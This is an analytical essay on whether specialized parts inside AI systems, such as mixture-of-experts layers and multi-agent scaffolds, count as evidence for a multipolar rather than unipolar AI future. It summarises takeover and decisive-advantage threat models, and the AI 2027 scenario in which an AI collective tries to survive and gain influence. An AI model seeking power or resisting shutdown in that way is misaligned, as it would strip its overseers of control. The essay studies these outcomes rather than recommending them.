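# Mixture-of-experts layers and multi-agent scaffolds as specialization inside one AI system

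## What a multipolar forecast claims, and two kinds of division of labor

Many AI systems divide their work among specialized parts. An AI system here means the set of models, software and computers that run together under one party's control. A model is a program that gets its abilities from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer, and its weights are the learned numbers that make it up. An instance is one running copy of a model. A company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once.

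An AI system can divide work inside the network or in the software around it. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer divides work inside the network. It contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small learned function, the router, picks a few of them to process each token (a word or a piece of one). Each expert is part of one model rather than a separate model. The software around the network, called a scaffold, gives a model tools, memory and a control loop. Some scaffolds coordinate several model instances at once. In these, an orchestrator splits a task, assigns the pieces to subagents and combines the results. The orchestrator may be an ordinary program or a model, and each subagent is an instance that it starts for one piece of the task.

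Both arrangements look a little like an economy, and some writers take them as a sign that advanced AI will be many systems rather than one. Such forecasts are called multipolar, a term from international relations. According to the entry on polarity at the EA Forum (2021), a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, scholars in that field describe a world with one, two, or more than two centers of power as unipolar, bipolar or multipolar. Some also use "multipolar" for anything that is not unipolar, and that looser usage suits AI, where most of the argument is about whether there will be one power or several.

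A center of power, or pole, is a party with substantial power that no other party can direct or switch off at will. In a multipolar outcome, several poles with advanced AI coexist, and in a unipolar outcome, a single pole can prevail over all others. Poles are counted by party, not by AI system. A state that runs ten thousand instances and can stop any of them is one pole, while two rival states that each run a copy of the same model are two poles. A company that its government can shut down at will is not a pole, however many models it owns.

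The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein instead count the AIs themselves. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, they define a unipolar scenario as a future shaped by one extremely powerful artificial superintelligence, and a multipolar scenario as a future shaped by several, through cooperation or conflict. The two ways of counting agree here because they assume that each AI acts autonomously and seeks power for itself, which makes it its own party, but the counts differ once an AI answers to an owner.

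Their simplest model is worth a look because it makes plain what a multipolar forecast has to get right. It has two AIs. The first attacks as soon as it can, the second prepares a defense as soon as it can, and an attack succeeds only if the defense is not yet ready. Write AT for the time an attack takes, DT for the time a defense takes, and LT for the lag between the two AIs' starts. The outcome is unipolar exactly when

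AT < LT + DT.

If the second AI starts 60 days after the first, an attack takes 6 days and a defense takes 3, the first AI wins easily. If the lag is 5 days, an attack takes 30 and a defense takes 10, the second AI's defense is ready on day 15, before the attack is, and both survive. The model is crude, since it allows only one round of conflict and no bargaining, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out. It also has no term for how many specialized parts either AI has. A good internal division of labor might shorten the attack or the defense, which could change the result in either direction.

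### What a singleton can contain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for the unipolar side. His *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other relevant respects, large enough for "complete world domination". Whether the leading AI project gets such a lead depends heavily on how long AI takes to go from human-level to strongly superhuman. If the transition takes hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish it before anyone else has begun. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

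The outcome is less obvious in the middle case, where Bostrom imagines a climb of twelve months and a leader who is six months ahead. The AI takes nine months to reach the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to finish the climb. The leader finishes in month twelve, three months before the follower reaches even the nine-month stage. The leader therefore has a chance to shut the follower down, even though both projects were under way at once.

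A country with such a lead may not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage for part of that time, but it did not try to conquer the world. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under the control of an international agency, but Stalin rejected it.

The United States might have created a singleton, by force or by treaty. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies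 within reach.

All of this concerns only the top level. A singleton "need not be monolithic", Bostrom writes, and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with disparate goals, much as a liberal democracy does. He lists a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine as possible forms. The machine might stay so far in the background that its inhabitants hardly notice it, and it might use evolutionary algorithms, for instance, to create diversity within itself if that served its goals. A well-meaning singleton would also have a practical reason to keep different societies going inside its borders. It would have no neighbors, whereas a badly run state today can lose people to its neighbors, copy their successes or succumb to them.

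Bostrom defines a singleton broadly enough to include a world where all advanced cultures share the same basic values, or where a moral code has spread everywhere and its followers enforce it on one another. No one party need be able to command the rest in these cases, so a singleton could in principle have several poles. For most purposes, a singleton and a world with one pole can be treated as the same thing, but calling a world a singleton means only that it can act as a unit, which implies less about what the world contains than the word suggests.

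Bostrom treats specialization within a single AI system as a source of strength for the center. Large human organizations lose much of what they gain from size to bureaucracy and to employees whose goals differ from the organization's. An AI's modules need not have preferences of their own, so the AI could grow with less of this loss, and it would have no disgruntled staff for a rival to bribe. A single unified agent also avoids a problem that human conspirators face when they seize power together. If sixty of a hundred conspirators disenfranchise the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five to the remaining fifteen, so each conspirator has reason to fear the first step.

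He also describes a case in which the parts are whole minds with different skills. If human brains could be run as software, one such mind could be copied many times, with one copy trained in accounting, another in electrical engineering, and so on. Bostrom calls such a group a superorganism, a term he takes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Its members need not be copies of one original, but Bostrom says they must all be fully committed to a common goal. He notes that building a superorganism would require at least a partial solution to the problem of controlling an AI's goals. His argument therefore makes a substantial assumption that the members are loyal. If they are, the workforce counts as one pole, however varied its skills.

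### Workshop and society

The economic case for many AIs starts from the gains of specialization. A worker or machine that concentrates on one task usually does it better and more cheaply than a generalist. The same should be true of AI, so a system tuned for protein design will beat an equally costly system tuned for everything. Specialists need what other specialists produce, so they trade. Trade can benefit even a party that is better than its partners at every task, because it lets that party spend more time on the task where its advantage is greatest. As an economy advances, specialties become narrower and trade increases. On this reasoning, an advanced AI economy should look like an advanced human one, with many different AIs that depend on trade with each other and no single AI that does everything.

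The argument can go wrong when it moves from specialists to traders, a problem that goes back to the most famous example in the literature, the pin factory that opens Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Making a pin took about eighteen distinct operations, with different men drawing out the wire, straightening it, cutting it and pointing it. Smith had seen a small, poorly equipped shop where ten men made upwards of 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Working alone and untrained, none of them could have made twenty a day, and perhaps not even one, so division of labor had multiplied their output at least 240 times. But the men did not sell one another wire and pinheads, because they worked together in one shop that produced finished pins.

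The same chapter ends with a second example, the coarse woollen coat of a day-laborer. A shepherd, a wool sorter, a comber, a dyer, a spinner, a weaver and many others helped make it, as did the merchants and sailors who brought the dyes from distant countries. Most of these people never met, and no one directed them all. Smith uses the coat and the pin to illustrate the same principle. The main difference he mentions is that the division of labor is easier to notice in a trifling manufacture, where all the workers can fit into a single workhouse and a spectator can see every branch at once. A great manufacture employs too many people for that.

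In the chapter on manufacture in *Capital Volume One*, Karl Marx argues that division of labor within society and within a workshop differ "not only in degree, but also in kind". He thought Smith had missed this, the main difference between them. Marx grants that the two look alike: a cattle-breeder produces hides, a tanner turns them into leather, and a shoemaker turns the leather into boots, so each product is a step toward the next, as in a workshop. But the breeder, the tanner and the shoemaker each own something that they sell, while a worker who does one operation in a workshop has no product to sell, since only the common product of all the workers goes to market.

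Marx derives a difference in command from this difference in ownership. In the workshop, one capitalist owns the means of production and decides in advance how many workers to assign to each task. Outside the workshop, the means of production are spread among independent producers, who recognize no authority but competition and learn from prices, after the fact, whether they made too much or too little. Marx called the first arrangement despotism and the second anarchy, but the distinction does not depend on his politics. Applying it only requires asking who owns the output of a part and who can tell that part what to do.

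Marx also gives examples that separate division of labor from trade. In the old Indian village communities he describes, a smith, a potter, a barber, a washerman and a dozen or so others each had a fixed occupation, and the community supported them all. The villages had plenty of specialization but hardly any internal market. He also notes that the worst charge defenders of the factory system could bring against a planned economy was that it would turn society into "one immense factory". They meant this as a warning, but it also coherently describes a world with any number of specialties and a single authority over all of them.

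The economist Herbert Simon argued that people badly underestimate how much of a modern economy operates inside organizations rather than through markets. In *Organizations and Markets*, Simon (1991) proposes that "organizational economy" is a better name than "market economy" for what industrial societies have. In a passage quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Some Ruminations from Mars on Organizations and Informal Jobs* (2020), he imagines a Martian approaching Earth with a telescope that shows social structures. Firms appear as solid green areas, with faint contours inside for their departments. Red lines between firms show market transactions, and pale blue lines show the authority of bosses over workers. Over the United States, the Soviet Union, urban China or the European Community, the Martian would see mostly green, because nearly everyone is an employee. It would report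 "large green areas interconnected by red lines", and would be unlikely to describe a web of red lines with green spots in it.

Over poorer and more rural regions the green shrinks, and the visitor sees mostly black dots, the families and villages that produce much of what they need. Conversable Economist pairs the passage with International Labour Organization figures that fit this picture. About 60 percent of the world's workers have informal jobs, working for themselves or in a family business without regular wages. In low-income countries the share is nearer 90 percent, and fewer than one in five workers earns a wage or salary. So in rich economies, where specialization has gone furthest, much of it happens under an employer's direction.

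That is a reason to hesitate before going from "specialized" to "independent", but it does not show that everything ends up in one green area. Simon's landscape has a great many firms, with red lines between them even where the green is thickest. The borders also move. One green area splits when a firm sells off a division, and another absorbs its neighbor. Marx had noticed the same thing in manufacture, where an operation that begins inside a workshop can become a separate trade. Ronald Coase's theory of the firm addresses why the border between firm and market falls where it does, and an AI economy would need such a border too.

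The pin shop and the coat correspond to two ways in which AI might specialize. Internal specialization, like that in the pin shop, is division of labor among the parts of one AI system. External specialization, like that behind the coat, is division of labor among independently owned systems that must trade or bargain for what they need. An expert in an MoE layer has no output of its own to sell, and a subagent ordinarily hands its result to the orchestrator that started it, so both appear to be cases of internal specialization. This may be wrong, since a part might be able to work alone, have aims that differ from the system's, or belong to somebody else. A company that pays to use a rival's model is closer to external specialization. Supporters of the multipolar forecast cite growing specialization of both kinds, but the forecast is about the number of poles, so the next question is which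 kind is evidence about that number.

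## The case that specialized parts point to many AIs

Most writers who expect many advanced AIs rather than one start with subjects far removed from power. One starts with the price of training, others with how models reason or how scientists make discoveries. Their conclusions also differ in strength. An author can predict many models without predicting many minds, and one owner might still control many minds.

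### One training budget, many models

The researcher Eric Drexler makes the most concrete argument in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), where he points out that the computing budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each. Parameters are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.

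These figures follow from a rule about how training costs grow. Each token of training text takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, and the cost C is proportional to N × D. A larger model also needs more text to make good use of its size, and the best amount of text grows in step with N. The cost therefore grows with the square of the size:

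C ∝ N × D and D ∝ N, so C ∝ N².

A model one tenth the size costs one hundredth as much to train. Suppose, for illustration, that every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter. Then N × D is 5 × 10²⁴ for each row of this table, so all three options cost the same:

| Number of models | Parameters in each | Training tokens for each | Parameters in total | Training tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
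| 1 | 500 billion | 10 trillion | 500 billion | 10 trillion |
| 100 | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 5 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 100 billion | 50 trillion | 1,000 trillion |

Splitting a budget among n equal models shrinks each one by a factof √n, so the total parameter count rises by √n. Drexler therefore says the smaller models together have 10 to 100 times the information capacity of the large one. The cost of producing a token is also roughly proportional to model size, so a dollar buys 10 to 100 times as much output from the smaller models.

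The extra capacity is useful only if the models learn different things. At the ratio assumed here, the 10,000 specialists together would train on a hundred times as much text as the single large model. If they all trained on the same text instead, much of what they learned would overlap, and each has to learn basic grammar in any case. Drexler adds that the 10,000-model figure accounts only for computation.

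Doubling a model's size still quadruples its training compute when the model uses MoE layers. These layers use only some of their parameters for each token, which divides the compute by a constant. If a tenth of the parameters are active, training takes about a tenth as much compute at any size. The arithmetic is therefore an argument for separate specialized models, not for experts inside an MoE layer.

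Drexler argues that the industry has kept training generalists, despite the apparent savings from specialists, because specialists create two problems unrelated to computing. First, someone has to decide where a specialist would help, choose its training data and judge its output, and the people who can do this are employed by hospitals, universities and engineering departments, not AI companies. Second, someone has to pick the right specialist for each job and carry the context from one to the next. AI companies avoided both problems by training a single model on everything, because capital was easier to obtain than expertise and coordination.

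He expects AI to lower both costs. An AI assistant could guide cardiologists through building a cardiology model, and a large general model could direct work to the specialist models. Each improvement makes the other more valuable, since better coordination makes more specialists worth having. One of his examples is Biomni, a Stanford system from 2025 in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Only some of the software packages contain trained models, so Biomni is a better example of orchestration than of many AIs.

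Large models still have a role in this picture as coordinators. They interpret requests, keep track of context and delegate, while smaller models supply depth and volume, so generality becomes one specialty among others. Drexler concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, will emerge as an ecosystem rather than a monolithic superintelligence. He compares the large model to the prefrontal cortex in a brain, the CPU in a computer and the prime contractor in a supply chain. The cortex and the CPU coordinate parts of one organism or machine, whereas a prime contractor deals with independent firms, so these comparisons leave open whether the specialization is internal or external.

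Drexler expects modular designs to let more organizations take part in AI development. But he warns that a model specialized in orchestration could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities of its own. With such a coordinator, very few people could control an ecosystem of ten thousand models.

### An older idea, and a newer one

The idea predates today's language models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that general intelligence could consist of comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of task-focused systems that includes the service of building new ones. He cited Adam Smith's account of divided labor in pin-making and a 2017 MoE translation system whose thousands of experts developed their own specialties during training. Drexler expected more such specialization, because he thought the incentive to divide labor could only grow as tasks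 became broader.

Drexler wrote that organizational centralization and the architecture of tasks are "only loosely coupled", so he did not infer that dividing tasks would also divide control. Automated AI research might stay spread across many groups, or a leader with fast-improving proprietary tools might pull far ahead. He accepted that a large enough lead could give its holder what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

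Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose "societies" of small models, each trained to a superhuman level in one domain using structured material such as knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of linked items. A small general-purpose model would divide each request among these specialists. To evaluate a new drug, it would send the legal questions to one specialist and the biochemical questions to another, and the specialists would then reconcile their findings.

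Much of the appeal is practical. Only the relevant specialists run for each query, which saves energy, and an organization can replace one without retraining the rest. Belova and colleagues think such a society of specialists could approach the breadth of AGI and make a single giant model redundant. They hope people will run these societies on phones and other local devices, which would spread the technology widely. Yet a single organization can build such a "society" for its own use, so we can infer little from the word about who interacts with whom.

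### From an inner debate to a city of agents

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas all work with Paradigms of Intelligence, a Google research team. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), they write that they expect the next intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing growth in intelligence, to be plural, social and bound up with human beings. They call the traditional picture of a single mind that improves itself until it is godlike "almost certainly wrong".

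Evans and colleagues start with a single model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and in some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, these steps resemble a debate among several voices that question and correct one another. They call this a "society of thought". Nobody trained the models to debate, but the behavior increases when developers reward a model only for accurate reasoning. Evans and colleagues see this as support for an old idea in psychology and philosophy, that good reasoning is a social process even when it happens in one head.

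They also argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with group size. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy moved knowledge out of people's heads and into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy as a whole, but the system he worked in could manage things beyond his own ability.

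Agents that copy themselves combine these two lines of thought. An agent with a difficult task can start several copies of itself, give each a different piece, and combine their results. If a copy meets a subproblem it cannot solve, it can start its own group of copies. The structure expands where the problem is hard and collapses once the problem is solved. Evans and colleagues imagine the same pattern across a society of eight billion people and eventually trillions of agents, and compare the growth of intelligence to that of a city.

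*The Silicon Interior* (2026), an earlier companion essay by the same three authors, is blunter. It predicts that the Singularity, traditionally the moment when machine intelligence far outpaces ours, "will not be singular" if it happens. The essay draws on events at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where 1.5 million agents outnumbered the human observers by nearly a hundred to one.

Some steps in this appealing argument are stronger than others. The voices in a reasoning model share one set of weights, and one agent started the copies in the second example. The history is better evidence for a future with many AIs, because language and writing connected people who were not under a common authority. But that history also includes bureaucracies, and a state with a large bureaucracy is still a single center of power.

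Evans and colleagues mostly make recommendations about power. They say governments should have AI systems to check the systems of companies and of other branches of government. For example, a labor department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's AI might review a risk assessment that the executive's AI produced. "Power must check power", they write, and they want designers to deliberately build conflict and oversight into institutions. That advice would be unnecessary if having many minds produced a balance of power by itself.

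Still, they draw a political conclusion from plurality. They argue that thinking in terms of a monolithic singularity leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. They therefore treat the expected number of minds as a reason to worry less about a single dominant AI. This moves them toward the multipolar forecast, though they never say how many independent parties they expect.

### Patchwork AGI

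General ability might also arrive without anyone setting out to build it. According to the patchwork AGI hypothesis, it first appears in a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually general.

Suppose a client wants a financial analysis of a company, and no available agent can produce one alone. Agent A plans the job and asks agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and profit figures from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code that looks for trends in the figures, and agent A turns everything into a report. With enough agents that have enough different skills, the group might eventually be able to do most of what people do.

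This matters for safety because a developer who tests agents one at a time might find nothing alarming in any of them. It would also be hard to tell when the threshold had been crossed, because no single laboratory would have a new model to announce.

The four agents may be copies of one base model that differ only in their tools and instructions, or they may come from four companies that charge one another for their services. The story of A to D fits both arrangements equally well, but only the second involves external specialization. A single developer could even design the whole set and sell it as one modular AGI. That case is best kept separate from the patchwork hypothesis, in which general ability emerges from agents that various parties have deployed for their own reasons.

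The patchwork hypothesis is about where general ability may come from, and it leaves open who ends up controlling it. Even a true patchwork may not stay balanced. A group of agents that works well together could outcompete the rest of the market and use its earnings to buy more computing power, or the owner of the best orchestrator could collect most of the profit.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea of a collective to artificial superintelligence, which it describes as a system more capable than large organizations of people. It gives four ways to get there from AGI. Developers could scale up existing methods or find new ones, AI could improve itself, or superintelligence could emerge from large collectives of agents. On this account, all four may happen in parallel, so a very large model could be a member of a very large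 collective.

### Diverse teams and discovery

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) complain that the AI field thinks in terms of individuals. Companies launch single models, benchmarks rank them, and planners talk about the arrival of "the" AGI. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that diverse teams of AI agents would be better at making deep discoveries. This is an argument about research, though the title sounds more like a multipolar forecast than any other cited here.

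Part of their case rests on a mathematical result that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. When a problem is hard enough, a group of solvers with different methods can be expected to outperform a group of the best individual solvers. The best solvers tend to get stuck in the same places, whereas a diverse group usually has someone who can continue from where another member stopped.

Diversity also protects a community from settling on an answer too early. For decades, researchers disagreed about whether excess acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and work on the bacterial hypothesis nearly stopped. A few dissenters kept studying it, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that helped prove them right. If all researchers had reasoned the same way, they might have abandoned the correct answer.

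A third benefit is that a group can include both investigators who stick close to the evidence, and so miss some bold ideas, and investigators who chase bold ideas and are often wrong. Singer and Garzino Demo explain the Wright brothers' success by arguing that most of their contemporaries took more cautious approaches, which left room for a few people to try something unlikely. They add that AI teams should get these benefits more easily than human teams do, because models with different methods do not suffer from personal friction and can explore alternatives in parallel.

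Singer and Garzino Demo have a strict standard for what counts as "many", and MoE models don't meet it. They expect the experts in such a model to share blind spots, because the experts train together toward one objective and share much of the network. The experts also divide up the processing without really working together. Asking one model to criticize its own answer is better than nothing, but a gap in its training data will usually affect both the answer and the criticism.

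They want variation among the agents. The simplest kind comes from adding randomness to the outputs of identical models. A designer can also give copies of a model different roles, so that one approaches a social crisis as an economist and another as a political theorist. The deepest variation comes from different training data or network designs. The agents might work as a flat team, as a hierarchy under a lead investigator, or as a scientific ecosystem in which separate groups review and replicate one another's results.

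Two of these three sources of variation need only one underlying model, which is in slight tension with the worry about shared blind spots. Even the "many" in Singer and Garzino Demo's title could run on a single set of weights. More importantly for the number of poles, one laboratory could build the entire ecosystem, including its artificial funding agencies, and get the benefits they describe. Their claim is about inquiry; they do not predict that power will be divided, and their argument does not need it to be.

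### Many copies, many minds

Another argument for many AIs depends on copies rather than specialization. Hardware limits how large a model can be, but the machines that trained a model can run thousands of instances of it. This is partly because of batching, in which a processor loads a model's weights once and uses them to serve many requests together. If powerful AI resembles today's language models, a great many powerful minds will always be running at once.

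Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, so for every instance that can run today, there could hypothetically be more instances than there are people on Earth. They acknowledge considerable uncertainty in the estimate, and the newest models may need much more compute per instance, but even a small fraction of that growth would allow many copies to run.

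According to this argument, many copies lead to a multipolar world whether or not the copies have interests of their own. If they do, they can bargain, compete and betray one another as people do, and greater intelligence will not remove the incentive. Otherwise, control belongs to the people who write their instructions, and those people already compete with one another. The exceptions are a world with only one powerful agent and a world where all the copies of a model regard themselves as the same individual and cannot imagine having separate goals.

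The first half would be a strong argument if copies of a model turned out to have conflicting aims. In the second half, the number of powers is the number of people or organizations giving instructions, which would be the same whether each of them ran one instance or a million.

### The inference, step by step

Put together, these arguments suggest a chain of reasoning from specialized parts to a multipolar outcome:

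1. Dividing work among specialized parts lets an AI system do more, or do the same work for less.
2. Developers will therefore build advanced AI out of many specialized parts.
3. Each part is an AI in its own right, so advanced AI will consist of many AIs.
4. Each of these AIs, or its owner, will be a separate pole.
5. The outcome will therefore be multipolar.

*Orchestrating Intelligence* goes as far as premise 3. Drexler's arithmetic supports the first two premises. His ecosystem contains many AIs, but he does not claim that each AI, or each owner, will be an independent power. His 2019 report gives a reason for stopping there, because it treats the structure of tasks and the centralization of organizations as largely separate. Belova and colleagues also stop there, with a society of models that one organization can own.

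Singer and Garzino Demo accept premise 1 only for discovery, and they recommend diverse teams, whereas premise 2 predicts specialized ones. They would reject premise 3 for the experts in an MoE model, which they do not regard as distinct reasoners. Genewein and colleagues do not predict that collectives will prevail over the other routes to superintelligence. The patchwork hypothesis arrives at premise 3 through a market whose agents may well have different owners, but it allows that a group of agents or a single owner could later take over that market.

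The views diverge at premise 4. Evans and colleagues come close to accepting it when they use the plurality of minds to dismiss fears of a monolithic singularity, but they then retreat from it by calling for institutions that would make power check power. Only the argument from running copies reaches premise 5. That argument does not use premises 1 and 2, because it works equally well with identical copies, so it does not depend on specialization.

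## The case that specialized parts say nothing about the number of powers

The main objection to inferring many powers from many parts is that someone who expects a single dominant AI should also expect it to contain specialized parts. An observation supports one forecast over another only if it is more likely under the first, so finding specialized parts is no reason to prefer the multipolar forecast. Similarly, you can't infer whether a company is a monopoly from the fact that it has an accounting department, because monopolies and their smaller competitors both employ accountants.

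The objection applies only to the inference from "advanced AI will consist of many parts" to "several parties will hold power". It does not imply that one power will prevail, and it does not affect the economic case for specialists.

### Why a dominant system would have specialized parts

The savings from dividing work go to whoever pays for the computing, so a developer with no rivals left would have the same reason to divide its training budget as one with twenty. *Orchestrating Intelligence*, for example, calculates how best to divide a single training budget.

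Writers on superintelligence often describe a single AI in this way. Genewein and colleagues write that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. They deliberately set a high bar for what counts as superintelligence, partly to avoid having to decide where an individual ends and a collective begins. They also suggest that an instance could specialize by learning from many lifetimes' worth of simulated or replayed experience. Its operators could then run many copies of it while its skill was in demand and halt them afterwards.

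Genewein and colleagues think that either a market, through prices and auctions, or a central authority could coordinate this kind of labor. Central direction is hard in human organizations because nobody can listen to ten thousand employees, so information has to pass through layers of managers. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to every worker directly, and the workers might all be copies of one base agent. Genewein and colleagues do not predict that either arrangement will win, and would rather ask which forms of organization arise in which situations.

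Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes a small example of specialization under one owner. A swarm of coordinating agents searched software for security flaws, while other agents searched independently in places the researchers had assigned. The swarm's agents built their own tools and learned to specialize in particular types of flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the methods complemented each other. Within the directories assigned to the independent agents, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Anthropic nevertheless expects specialization and coordination to win out over uncoordinated search. If that is right, companies will build specialized swarms whether or not one company comes to dominate the others.

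This evidence has limits. According to Genewein and colleagues, specialization in today's AI collectives is often superficial because it comes from giving a general model different instructions. Many of the gains come from working in parallel instead. Genewein and colleagues also sketch two possible AI societies, one of very large groups of similar agents that cooperate closely, and one of highly diverse systems that organize themselves through something like a competitive market. If diversity and markets tend to go together, deep specialization might be slightly more likely in a world with many powers.

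### Three hundred thousand copies, one actor

Few forecasts show power as concentrated as it is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose closest rival is the Chinese developer DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of the model Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed.

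The copies form a "corporation-within-a-corporation". The earlier workforce of Agent-3 copies already has subdivisions and managers. OpenBrain also sells a smaller, cheaper model to the public and uses older models to check the work of newer ones. So the scenario includes plenty of internal division of labor.

AI 2027 refers to Agent-4 in the singular, even though it consists of many copies. People at OpenBrain begin to say "Agent-4 did this" or "Agent-4 thinks that", and they mean "the whole collective" rather than any particular copy. The scenario keeps this usage from then on and defends it in a note, on the grounds that the collective is much more homogeneous than any human organization and has far weaker internal factions. In the story, individual copies don't mind being shut down, since this happens constantly in ordinary research and resisting it would slow the work, but the collective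 tries to survive and gain influence.

The note shows that a forecast of concentrated power is easily compatible with a huge number of instances doing different jobs. It is less helpful for systems built from separately trained specialists, because it justifies using the singular by how alike the copies are, and ten thousand models trained on different material would be less alike. Bostrom's group of minds trained in different professions is closer to that case, but he assumes that its members are loyal.

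In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the team chose a single leading company because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they began writing in early 2024. He now thinks a close race is more likely, and that they could have foreseen it if they had guessed that computing power would not be very concentrated. He attributes OpenAI's early lead mostly to a head start in using more computing power than others. His reasons concern how computing power is spread among companies and don't involve the internal design of any company's AI.

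The follow-up scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also adds owners to the story by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. Lifland told AXRP that several close competitors might make it harder to concentrate power, because different organizations would write the rules for their AIs and could check one another. But he said that if the government favored one company, that company could probably crush the others even if their AIs were almost as good.

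### How far the odds move

A short calculation shows how much the discovery of specialized parts should change a forecast. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds you started with by a ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if multipolar) ÷ P(observation if unipolar)

Suppose you think a multipolar and a unipolar outcome are equally likely, and that internal specialization has a probability of 0.95 under either outcome. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so finding specialized parts leaves the odds at 1 to 1.

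If specialization is a little less likely in a unipolar world, with a probability of 0.90, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. The probability of a multipolar outcome then rises from 50% to about 51%.

Other observations could be far more informative, such as a finding that leading developers depend on rivals for skills they cannot build themselves. Such a developer would struggle to prevail over everyone else, since its suppliers could cut it off. If this finding has a probability of 0.6 under the multipolar forecast and 0.2 under the unipolar one, the ratio is 3, and the probability of a multipolar outcome rises to 75%. The table repeats these calculations for someone who starts out more skeptical. All the probabilities are illustrative, not estimates.

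| Observation | Probability if multipolar | Probability if unipolar | Ratio | Multipolar, starting from 50% | Multipolar, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal specialization, equally expected | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Internal specialization, slightly less expected if unipolar | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% | 21% |
| Leading developers depend on rivals for skills they cannot build | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 75% | 43% |

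Collecting more examples of internal specialization does not help much either. It would take about twenty independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, to match a single one with a ratio of 3. Examples from different laboratories are not independent in this sense, because they have a common cause, which is that dividing work is more efficient for all of them. Once you know that, a tenth modular system adds little evidence.

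Failing to find specialization would be stronger evidence. If the probability of finding it is 0.95 under the multipolar forecast and 0.90 under the unipolar one, the probability of not finding it is 0.05 and 0.10 respectively. That ratio of one half would lower the probability of a multipolar outcome from 50% to 33%. Finding specialized parts is some evidence about the number of powers, but very little.

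The result depends most on how likely specialization is if one power prevails. Some people picture the unipolar future as a single undivided mind that improves itself, which is the picture Evans and colleagues attack. They might give internal specialization a probability of only 0.3 in that future. The ratio would then be a little over 3, and finding specialized parts would raise the multipolar forecast from 50% to 76%. That update would be reasonable for someone who had expected an undivided mind, but it would be better to correct the 0.3 first, because one power can own a divided system.

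Others have published several parts of this argument. Bostrom distinguished the number of agencies at the top of the world from the variety beneath them. Genewein and colleagues allow one superintelligence to have millions of instances. Lifland told AXRP that for aligned AIs, meaning those that do what the people in charge of them intend, what matters most is who controls them and sets their rules, "not how many there are". None of them compares the probability of internal specialization under the two forecasts, and neither the numbers above nor the four questions below come from them.

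### Four questions about a part

If external specialization is the informative kind, there has to be a way to recognize it. The definition of a pole provides one, because it depends on who can direct a party or switch it off. To apply the definition to a specialized part, ask:

1. Who holds the weights and the computers? Whoever holds them can stop the part, copy it or change it.
2. Who sets the objective? A part may choose its own methods and still work toward a goal that someone else chose.
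3. Can the part refuse or leave? Refusal matters only if the part can make it last. An instance that declines a task has little power if its operator can delete it and start another.
4. Can the rest of the system replace it at will? If losing the part would cripple everything else, the others may have a switch that they cannot afford to use.

The answers can differ for the same part, so it is best to ask all four questions. A subagent is an easy case, because the company that runs the orchestrator usually controls its instructions and can start another one. When a company rents a rival's model, the answers are mixed:

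| Question | Subagent run by its orchestrator's owner | Model rented from a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights and computers? | The owner of the whole system | The rival |
| Who sets the objective? | The orchestrator, on the owner's behalf | The customer, within the rival's rules |
| Can the part refuse or leave? | It may decline a task, but the owner can restart it | The rival can end the service |
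| Can the rest replace it at will? | Usually | Only if a good enough substitute exists |

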